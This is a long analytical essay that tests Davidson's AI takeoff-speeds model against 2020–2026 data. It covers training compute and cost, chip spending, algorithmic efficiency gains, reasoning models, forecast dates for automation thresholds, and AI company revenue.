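The first and last rows together imply that the largest run would grow about 2.6-fold a year until 2030. The third row gives a range because Davidson's figures for the share are inconsistent. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates a tenfold increase every two years, or about threefold a year, while his totals use about twofold. Both rates are slower than the tenfold increase every 18 months that he calculated for 2012 to 2018, because he expected it to become harder to spread one run across many more chips.

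### What the largest runs cost

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so estimates have to start from the amount of compute it used. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of July 2026, the largest run it knew of was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP, almost 170 times as much as PaLM.

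There are two rough ways to estimate what Grok 4 cost to train. The first starts from PaLM. If PaLM cost $10 million and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, a run 170 times larger would have cost about $760 million three years later. The second uses the price OpenAI paid for computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025. During that year, its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit) to about 1.7 million, so it paid roughly $1.70 per H100-equivalent hour. At that price, Grok 4 would have cost about $600 million to train if chips reach 40% of their peak speed during training. xAI's actual costs were different because it owns its main data centres, but Davidson's forecast also used rental prices.

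By either estimate, the cost of the largest known run grew about fourfold a year from 2022 to 2025. Steady growth from $10 million to $4 billion would have raised that cost to only about $95 million by 2025.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with projections for the next few years. He found Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts fairly close on both spending and FLOP per dollar. He put the growth of physical compute at 3.6-fold a year, lower than Epoch AI's fivefold, probably because his figure includes projections of slower growth. Spending on the largest run was therefore well ahead of the forecast up to 2025, but may not stay as far ahead.

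The record for the largest known training run also stopped rising. At fivefold growth, it would have reached about 2.5e27 FLOP by the middle of 2026, but Epoch AI knew of no model trained with that much compute. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so a larger run may have gone unreported.

### World spending on chips

Davidson's report put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year and the revenue of the whole semiconductor industry at $550 billion. Nvidia alone had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Data centres supplied about 93% of it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was therefore about $430 billion at an annual rate, more than 20 times the 2022 market for AI chips. Davidson had cited projections of 15-fold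 growth by 2030.

Capital spending has followed a similar path. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, which is almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it already used up most of their operating profits.

These growth rates are far above Davidson's 22%, but he forecast the number of chips and deliberately left out any rise in their price. Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of its quarterly revenue as net income, so some of the extra spending reflects prices raised by scarcity. Davidson's forecast also covered all computing chips, not just those for AI. He noticed that the AI chip market was already growing at about 30% a year, but gave this little weight because AI chips were probably displacing other chips in the same factories.

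Measuring computing power avoids the problem of prices. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at about sixfold. With chips improving 30% a year, 2.5-fold growth means the quantity of chips almost doubles each year. Davidson had said he would be surprised by growth above 40%, which in his continuously compounded terms is about 1.5-fold a year.

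Comparing AI chips with all graphics chips, whatever their use, also accounts for displacement. For Davidson's report, the researcher Drew Lohn estimated that the world's discrete graphics chips could perform about 2e28 FLOP if they ran non-stop for a year. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, which could perform about 6e29 FLOP in a year, or 30 times as much. Davidson's post-wake-up growth rates would have given roughly a fivefold increase over the same period. He warned that Lohn's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and an underestimate by a factor of six would be enough to explain the difference. But revenue, capital spending and chip sales all indicate that the supply of AI computing has grown much faster than it does in the model.

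### What a dollar buys

Davidson forecast FLOP per dollar more accurately than any other physical input. He assumed it would double about every three years. Epoch AI estimates that it improves by about 30% a year for AI chips, which means it doubles every 2.6 years.

Renters have not always benefited from this improvement. By May 2026, demand had pushed up the hourly rental price of a graphics chip by about 30%, cancelling roughly a year of progress. Davidson's simplified treatment leaves out this effect, so a surge in spending buys less computing in the short run than his equation implies.

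The FLOP has also become a less uniform unit. Chips can do more operations per second when they store each number with fewer bits. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, writes that Nvidia's older chips ran about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, while its new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. A developer who manages to train with 8-bit numbers therefore gains much more than the usual yearly improvement. Two runs with the same FLOP count may also have cost quite different amounts.

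### Longer runs and a larger share

A developer can also make a run bigger by training for longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson and Cotra left this out. Their forecasts implied that physical compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year, compared with Crox's 3.6. If they were nearly right about spending and chips, longer runs explain most of the difference and have been adding about 30% a year to the compute used in a run. At that rate, a run that took two months in 2022 would take almost six in 2026.

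Training time cannot keep growing for long. A developer who trains one model for a year or more ends up with a system based on old chips and algorithms, and competitors who started later will have overtaken it. Longer training runs contributed to the fast growth before 2026, so that source of growth will add little during the rest of the period.

Davidson had no separate input for the length of a training run, but his measure of a run's share can account for it. He defined the share as a fraction of all the operations the world's chips could perform in a year, so his 10% ceiling could mean, for example, using 30% of the world's computing power for four months.

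By this measure, PaLM used about 0.015% of Lohn's total for 2022. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Grok 4's training run would have taken about 0.1% of their yearly capacity, or about 0.3% of the capacity of the smaller stock a year earlier. The share therefore grew roughly two- to threefold a year, the pace Davidson expected only after wake-up. The comparison is rough because the 2022 total includes chips for video games, while the later one counts only AI chips.

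### Whether wake-up came early

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the simulated surge in AI spending begins in the 2030s, when AI reaches the wake-up trigger of 6% of cognitive tasks (about $3 trillion a year). The actual surge began in 2023, when Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled after the success of ChatGPT. By Davidson's estimate, AI was still below 1% of cognitive tasks at that point.

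AI companies' revenue was still far below the trigger three years later. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026, about 1.5% of $3 trillion. Because revenue trails capability, AI may have passed 6% by then even with revenue far below $3 trillion. AI had almost certainly not passed 6% in 2023.

Davidson's written argument fits these events better than his code does. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he wrote that wake-up would come at the latest when AI was producing trillions of dollars of value, and probably much earlier, once impressive demonstrations made its potential obvious. The simulation contains only the 6% trigger, so it delays the surge until AI is already very useful.

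Davidson expected the supply of chips to become the main limit on growth after wake-up, and high rental prices suggest that it had by 2026. He also expected governments and militaries to wake up, but the companies building most of the new data centres were still paying for them largely from their own profits, and nothing on the scale of his wartime comparisons had begun.

An early wake-up brings full automation closer, but it could shorten or lengthen the span. In the model, FLOP per dollar responds slowly to extra research spending, so if wake-up comes well before the 20% threshold, part of that delay is over when the span begins. But developers may already have used up much of the room to give one run a larger share of the world's chips. Whether they have depends on how large recent training runs are.

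### Frontier models from smaller runs

Figures in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, make run size a much poorer guide to capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. backslashN cites a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, an older and less capable system.

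At the rental prices estimated above, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $120 million to $150 million. In Davidson's forecast, steady growth towards $4 billion in 2030 would put the largest run of 2026 at about $200 million, so most of the year's Claude models cost less than that. They used at most 33 times as many FLOP as PaLM, which means growth of no more than 2.4-fold a year, slightly slower than he expected.

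Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 1e26 FLOP would cost between 1% and 2% of that quarterly total.

The word "most" allows exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 1e26 FLOP, and guesses about 3e26 for Fable 5.0. Even at 3e26 FLOP, the run would have cost less than 5% of the quarter's spending.

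Much of the rest goes to work that isn't counted in the size of any single run. According to a detailed account of Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic still needs large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Serving customers also takes a great deal. In work included in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how laboratories divide their compute. This is one of three measurements it presents, along with AI's share of research work and the oversight of AI agents.

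The balance within training has shifted as well. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage, pretraining, accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and a lower "loss" means better predictions. Kaplan compared this loss with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. The results for four OpenAI models show how far the two can come apart:

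| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

After pretraining, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Most of that gain must have come from reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored lower than o1 and o3.

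### What this does to the model

Better algorithms can raise effective compute quickly even when physical compute rises slowly, so small training runs do not contradict the core equation. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. If so, Davidson's framework may still hold, with more of the growth coming from algorithms and less from larger budgets than he expected.

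It is harder to decide which computation to count as part of a training run. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation, or have existing models write its training data. The small model then benefits from computation that is not included in its own total. Nesov suggests that some of Claude Opus 4.8's ability may come from distillation from a larger Mythos model. Where this happens, part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from compute used on other models, and someone starting from nothing could not reproduce the model with the reported number of operations.

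The Full Takeoff Model includes some of this other computing, such as experiments. After wake-up, it also allows up to about 20% of the world's computing power to go to running AI systems that do software research. But these uses affect what AI can do only by improving the algorithms for the next large run.

A laboratory's total compute may now be a better indicator of its progress than its largest training run. OpenAI's total grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, much faster than the 2.4-fold ceiling for most Claude runs. Extra chips can support more experiments and reinforcement learning without making any final run much bigger. In that case, the size of training runs alone would understate how fast the inputs to AI progress were growing.

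The change also weakens one of the factors that slow takeoff in the model. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that progress could accelerate as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if runs hardly grow. In that case, reaching the ceiling on one run's share would slow the later part of the span less than Davidson calculated. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow that part, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

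These are one company's figures, and McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The company also uses them to argue that regulators should stop relying on 1e26 FLOP as the mark of a frontier model and lower the threshold to 1e25. Other laboratories may still depend more heavily on large runs.

### How much room is left

In 2022, Davidson saw room for a single training run to use a larger share of the world's computing power, and most of that room remains. If the world's AI computing power tripled again in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, it would end the year at nearly 50 million H100 equivalents. A training run that used a tenth of that capacity for a year would take about 1.5e29 FLOP. That is about 2.5 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's training compute and more than 3 orders of magnitude above that of most of the year's Claude models.

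No laboratory could reach the 10% ceiling immediately. OpenAI had about 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so a run of that size would have occupied most of its machines for a year. The capacity of one large data centre is a more realistic limit. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. Using all of it for four months at 40% of peak speed would allow a run of about 3e27 FLOP, at a rental cost of around $3.5 billion.

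In 2026, a developer could therefore have carried out a training run close to Davidson's $4 billion run for 2030 at a single existing site. It would have been at least 30 times larger than most of that year's Claude runs. An increase of 1.5 OOMs in a few months would cover more than a third of his best-guess gap, before counting algorithmic improvements. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

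Laboratories have reasons not to take this step. A bigger model usually costs more per answer, which matters when customers already want more output than the chips can supply. A very large run also takes machines away from experiments. But a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research would serve far fewer users and might accept the cost. Nesov expects the next increase to be moderate. He guesses that the model Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5e27 FLOP in pretraining, five times his estimate for Fable 5.0.

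After that, growth depends on how much of the world's computing the leading laboratories can obtain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If they had 20%, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To sustain fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

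This limit matters more for a long span than for a short one. If AI crossed the 20% threshold at the end of 2025, a three-year span would end in late 2028, while the leading laboratories could still take a larger share of the world's chips. A span of eight or ten years would continue well past that point, and slower growth in compute would then lengthen it further unless AI had raised output enough to pay for many more chips.

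## Algorithmic progress and the growth of effective compute

Davidson forecast algorithmic efficiency less accurately than the other two factors in his core equation. He expected it to double every 2 to 2.5 years, but the main estimates since then are that it doubles every five to eight months. The error affects his forecasts of both the date of full automation and the length of the span.

### Why the forecast was so low

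Davidson's rate goes back to one experiment. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports how much less computation newer networks needed to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Hernandez and Brown trained leading networks from the following years until each reached that accuracy, and counted the FLOP. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Under Moore's law, hardware would have improved only 11-fold over the same seven years.

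Cotra started from this result when she built Bio Anchors but assumed slower progress, for reasons given in passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes from her report. Hernandez and Brown had also reported that the computing needs of software for a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. The only other study she knew of, a 2013 survey of six fields, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She made the argument about benchmarks that Davidson later adopted, and she also thought that AI able to transform the economy might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She settled on a halving time of two to three years, and wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her forecast.

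Davidson used a similar rate and tied it to research effort. After wake-up, he expected spending on software research to grow at 25% a year and algorithmic efficiency to grow at 31%, about 1.25 times as fast. At that rate, just under 0.14 OOMs a year, algorithms account for only about a quarter of the growth in effective compute in his eight-year estimate. Bigger budgets and better chips account for the rest.

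The adjustment was meant to be cautious, but it went in the wrong direction. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points to later research in which the apparent speed of progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while the frontier offered far more room for improvement. The ImageNet figure was also uncertain. A later statistical analysis of the same task found that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

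### Two report cards, one set of data

For algorithms, John Crox's 2025 check of the model relied mainly on Epoch AI's data on language models. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed for a given accuracy at predicting text halved every eight to nine months, which is close to a threefold gain a year. In yearly multiples, the comparison in Astral Codex Ten comes out as follows:

| Input | Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts | Crox's figures |
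|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Measured in OOMs, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute. The rest comes from physical compute, mainly longer training runs.

Alexander's February 2026 review uses Crox's numbers, so it does not confirm them independently. Alexander concludes that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to the dates that most forecasters gave by 2026. He also credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with guessing earlier that Cotra's rate was too low. Hobbhahn had criticised Cotra for giving the rate a single fixed value, which made her forecast look more certain than it was.

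Crox puts the original model's growth at 2.5-fold a year, rather than Alexander's 3.6-fold, based on the default settings of the interactive model. Davidson's written forecast for the largest training run up to 2030, combined with his rate of algorithmic progress, gives about 3.4-fold, which is closer to Alexander's figure. Crox's estimate of actual growth is either 10.7-fold or about 12-fold, depending on whether he allows for a coming slowdown in physical compute. On any of these figures, growth in the 2023 model was no more than about a third of what Crox found.

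Crox then ran the model with new growth rates, which alone moved full automation from 2040, his reading of the original forecast, to late 2034. He also lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to about 2e32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone gave 2032, and both together gave late 2028. After he allowed for slower and faster scenarios, his average was 2030. The lower training requirement is much less certain than the growth rates, because it depends on his estimate of 2.5%, within a range of 1% to 10%.

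Crox found a smaller change in the length of takeoff. The time from wake-up to full automation fell from about four years to two or three. Takeoff itself would be somewhat shorter, because wake-up comes before the 20% threshold in the model. Takeoff shortened less than the faster algorithmic progress might suggest, partly because of how Crox entered that progress into the model. The model has no direct setting for it, so he kept Davidson's returns to research at 1.25 and made research effort grow 2.4-fold a year, which yields a threefold annual gain in efficiency. This assumes that more researchers and experiments explain the whole difference from Davidson's rate of progress. If research has also been more productive per unit of effort than Davidson thought, AI that does research will speed up progress more than it does in Crox's version.

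### Measuring progress on a common scale

Retraining old networks gives a clear answer for one task, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they cannot track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on both an easy and a harder benchmark connect the two. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the paper places all the models and benchmarks on one scale, where the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The capability scores that Kaplan compared with pretraining loss come from a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

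To separate algorithms from compute, they used a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, and b is the quality of the algorithms. k was estimated from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. b was then calculated for each frontier model. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. Better algorithms therefore raised capability each year by as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

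The uncertainty is large, and much of it comes from k:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means extra compute improves models only a little, so better algorithms must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result because it is far above earlier estimates and they cannot explain it, but they found no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the central estimate would be four- to fivefold. They got a higher estimate, about ninefold, when they looked at the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable.

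Their figures also give the growth of effective compute. Frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and dividing this by k gives the yearly rise in effective compute from chips and algorithms combined. With the average k, effective compute rises about 26-fold a year, or 1.4 OOMs. The range across the three generations is 1.2 to 2.0 OOMs a year. Even the lowest rate is more than twice the average in Davidson's eight-year estimate.

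Anthropic's disclosures allow a rough check that does not depend on k. Within about a year and a half of Grok 4, Anthropic had built more capable models with less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. Efficiency therefore rose more than fivefold over that time, and probably by much more, since the newer models were also better. Part of the difference may reflect an advantage that Anthropic already had over xAI in 2025. Kaplan describes the same pattern, attributing most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish also attributes a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms.

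### One large step: reasoning models

Progress may not have held steady at the sixfold rate. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their data and found one in April 2024, when the growth of frontier capability rose from about 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They connect this acceleration with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier in the year after September 2024 was a reasoning model.

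A weakness of this evidence is that when Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted unseen data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were again the main cause.

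For example, OpenAI's o3 was 0.74 units more capable on this scale than GPT-4o, although the two were almost equal after pretraining. OpenAI made this gain within about a year. With the average k, a developer using unchanged algorithms would have needed about 80 times as much training compute to achieve it.

Some of that improvement came from compute spent on each answer, because o3 reasons for much longer than GPT-4o. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores depend on how much compute a model uses while answering, but their equation includes only training compute, so the gain from longer reasoning counts as algorithmic progress. Davidson treated this gain separately, estimating that it would provide 1 to 3 OOMs by the time of full automation. A factor of 80 (1.9 OOMs) is near the middle of that range. If developers have already used much of this gain, it won't be available again during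 the span, and the growth rate measured in 2024 and 2025 would overstate growth after the threshold.

Progress has also come from pretraining, the first stage of training. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower pretraining loss than the company's earlier models, and its capability score was well above that of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss, so the lower loss came from better pretraining methods or a larger run.

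### Gains from data

Ho and colleagues count anything that reduces the training compute needed for a given capability as algorithmic progress, including better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 1e19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes.

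If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is far below the sixfold estimate, though about twice Davidson's rate in OOMs. Much of the difference may arise because the experiment covers only pretraining, which excludes gains from reinforcement learning, and uses only public recipes and data. The models were also tiny, trained with about a ten-millionth of the compute of a 1e26 FLOP run.

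The split matters for the 2023 model, which has no input for data and assumes that researchers and experiments produce all the gains in efficiency. Some improvements in data fit that assumption, such as filtering web pages or extracting text more cleanly, because they are software work that AI could take over. New material does not fit it if people have to write the material or if developers can only collect it from AI at work in real businesses. To the extent that past gains came from such material, automating research would speed up progress less than the model predicts.

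### Gains that depend on scale

Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. As Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), measured progress can therefore exaggerate how much would continue if training runs stopped growing. In his invented example, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 1e20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 1e25. A company that adopts the design and then builds much larger models will measure the bigger gain, although part of it came from the extra compute.

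The size of the error depends on how companies measure efficiency gains. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the newer model, the company would report an efficiency gain of about threefold. To measure the gain with compute held constant, it should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and 1e25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5e25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the error to be small because he thinks companies make such comparisons every few months, when their compute has grown only a little. His numbers are illustrative, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

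His answer applies to measurements inside companies, where he has heard rumours of tenfold gains a year. The problem is more likely to affect public estimates that compare models built years apart, because training compute grew a hundredfold or more in between. Ho and colleagues assume that the rate of progress is the same at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this.

### How long it takes to cross the gap

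A sixfold yearly gain from algorithms is 0.78 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Physical compute growing four- to fivefold a year adds 0.6 to 0.7, so effective compute grows by about 1.4 OOMs a year. At that rate, it grows by 4 OOMs in just under three years.

| Assumption | Algorithms (OOMs a year) | Physical compute (OOMs a year) | Total | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's average, with no help from AI | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 8 |
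| Patel and Han's gains, compute growing 4.5-fold | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Crox's figures | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate, compute growing 4.5-fold | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate, flat compute | 0.78 | 0 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Threefold gains, flat compute | 0.48 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |

These figures are best compared with Davidson's eight years, since both leave out any further acceleration from AI. On the central estimate, growth at the recent pace would cross his gap in about a third of the time he expected from human effort. That is roughly the three-year median of his simulations, in which AI speeds up research.

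Any acceleration would shorten the crossing. In the 2023 model, AI's help cut the crossing time by a factor of about 2.5, which would reduce 2.8 years to a little over one. This probably overstates the effect, because recent growth may already include some help from AI, but Ho and colleagues' data end in 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR reported. For the crossing to take three years, something would therefore have to offset AI's help, such as a wider gap, slower growth in compute or the end of one-off gains from reasoning.

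Flat training compute could provide that offset, and the small Claude runs of 2026 make flat compute look realistic. But the table's crossing time of five years assumes that algorithms kept improving only sixfold a year after training runs stopped growing. If capability continued to rise at 0.55 units a year with no increase in training compute, algorithms must have been improving 26-fold a year, and the crossing time would still be just under three years. The models of 2026 fit this case better than a slowdown, because progress kept up or accelerated while most of Anthropic's runs stayed below 1e26. Effective compute was therefore probably still growing by at least 1.4 OOMs a year, with a larger share of the growth coming from algorithms, reinforcement learning and computation outside the final run.

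This does not show that such growth can last. Laboratories were still rapidly adding chips for experiments, and algorithmic progress could slow if total compute stopped growing, even though it did not slow when training runs stayed flat. The 4-OOM distance may also be wrong, since faster growth with the same visible progress would mean that each OOM adds less capability than Davidson thought.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

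Placing a current model on Davidson's scale means multiplying its physical compute by all the efficiency gains since 2020. For a run of 1e26 FLOP and six years of progress, the result depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly efficiency gain since 2020 | Total gain | Effective compute | Distance below 1e32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson's forecast) | About 5 | 5e26 | 5.3 OOMs |
| 3-fold | About 730 | 7e28 | 3.1 OOMs |
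| 6-fold | About 47,000 | 5e30 | 1.3 OOMs |

At either of the newer rates, these models fall short of the 1e32 FLOP that Davidson thought would be enough for the 20% threshold, but they are much further along than he expected. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he calculated that a $1 billion run in 2030 would reach about 2e29 FLOP. At the sixfold rate, a typical Claude run passed 2e29 four years early and at a fraction of the price. At the threefold rate, it is within a factor of three of that figure.

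If effective compute keeps growing by 1.4 OOMs a year, with sixfold annual algorithmic gains, AI would reach the 20% threshold in late 2027 and full automation in the second half of 2030. If annual algorithmic gains are threefold and physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the dates are about late 2029 and early 2033. A single large training run could reach the threshold sooner. The largest data centre of mid-2026 could have carried out a run of about 3e27 FLOP in four months. With sixfold annual gains, that is equivalent to 1.4e32 FLOP of effective compute, slightly more than the threshold requires.

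These positions are much less reliable than the growth rates used to calculate them, because errors compound. Doubling the yearly gain from threefold to sixfold multiplies the six-year total by 64. Across the full range that Ho and colleagues consider possible, from no gain to fiftyfold a year, a run of 1e26 FLOP would count as anywhere from 1e26 to 1.6e36 effective FLOP. The top of that range exceeds Davidson's requirement for full automation, which AI had plainly not reached.

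The rate of efficiency gains has probably changed over the period too. If physical compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, the slower rise in capability before April 2024 implies efficiency gains of only about 1.8-fold a year, and the faster rise afterwards implies about 13-fold. Applying each rate to its own period, starting from the end of 2020, gives effective compute of about 7e29, roughly 2 OOMs below the threshold. Applying the faster rate to all six years would overstate the total by a factor of several hundred.

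More fundamentally, nobody has trained a model with 2020 algorithms on anything like 1e29 FLOP. The conversion therefore assumes that models using those algorithms would have kept improving with scale as the LLaMA models did, and that enough compute could have made up for the lack of later methods such as reinforcement learning on reasoning. When a model is distilled from another, the conversion also ignores the compute used to train the other model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason, but some of the Claude models may be distilled.

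AI's capabilities may therefore be better evidence of how close AI is to the model's thresholds. If AI could already readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks by the end of 2026, either efficiency gains were larger than sixfold a year or the 20% threshold required less than 1e32 FLOP. In the second case, more than 4 orders of magnitude would remain, unless full automation also requires less than Davidson thought.

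## AI revenue and its effect on economic output

In 2023 Davidson inferred how little work AI could do partly from its low revenue. He took labour's share to be half of a $100 trillion world economy. On that basis, 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year, wake-up corresponds to about $3 trillion a year, and the 20% threshold corresponds to about $10 trillion. The market estimates he used ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and he admitted that he did not know the methods behind them.

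The conversion values a task at what people earned for doing it and assumes that organisations use AI wherever this pays. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy copy of Davidson's summary, $10 trillion is a bit high because many tasks include some physical work. But output could rise by more than the wages replaced. In a toy version of the model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x), because the people it frees can move to the remaining tasks. If AI does far more of the automated work than people did, the multiple could rise to as much as 1/(1−x)³, using Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human work limits output. For x = 20%, output grows by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95.

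The toy model exaggerates the effect because labour is its only input. Even so, if organisations had already handed a fifth of cognitive work to AI, the effect would be obvious in economic statistics. Organisations clearly had not handed over that much by late 2026. How much of this work AI could take over is a separate question, and revenue is only indirect evidence about it.

### What AI companies earn

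The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before its stock-market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cites the amended filing, which shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

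OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites a person who put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost triple that of a year earlier. The third company in the table, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX's AI business reported revenue of $7.56 billion for the quarter, up from $813 million, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

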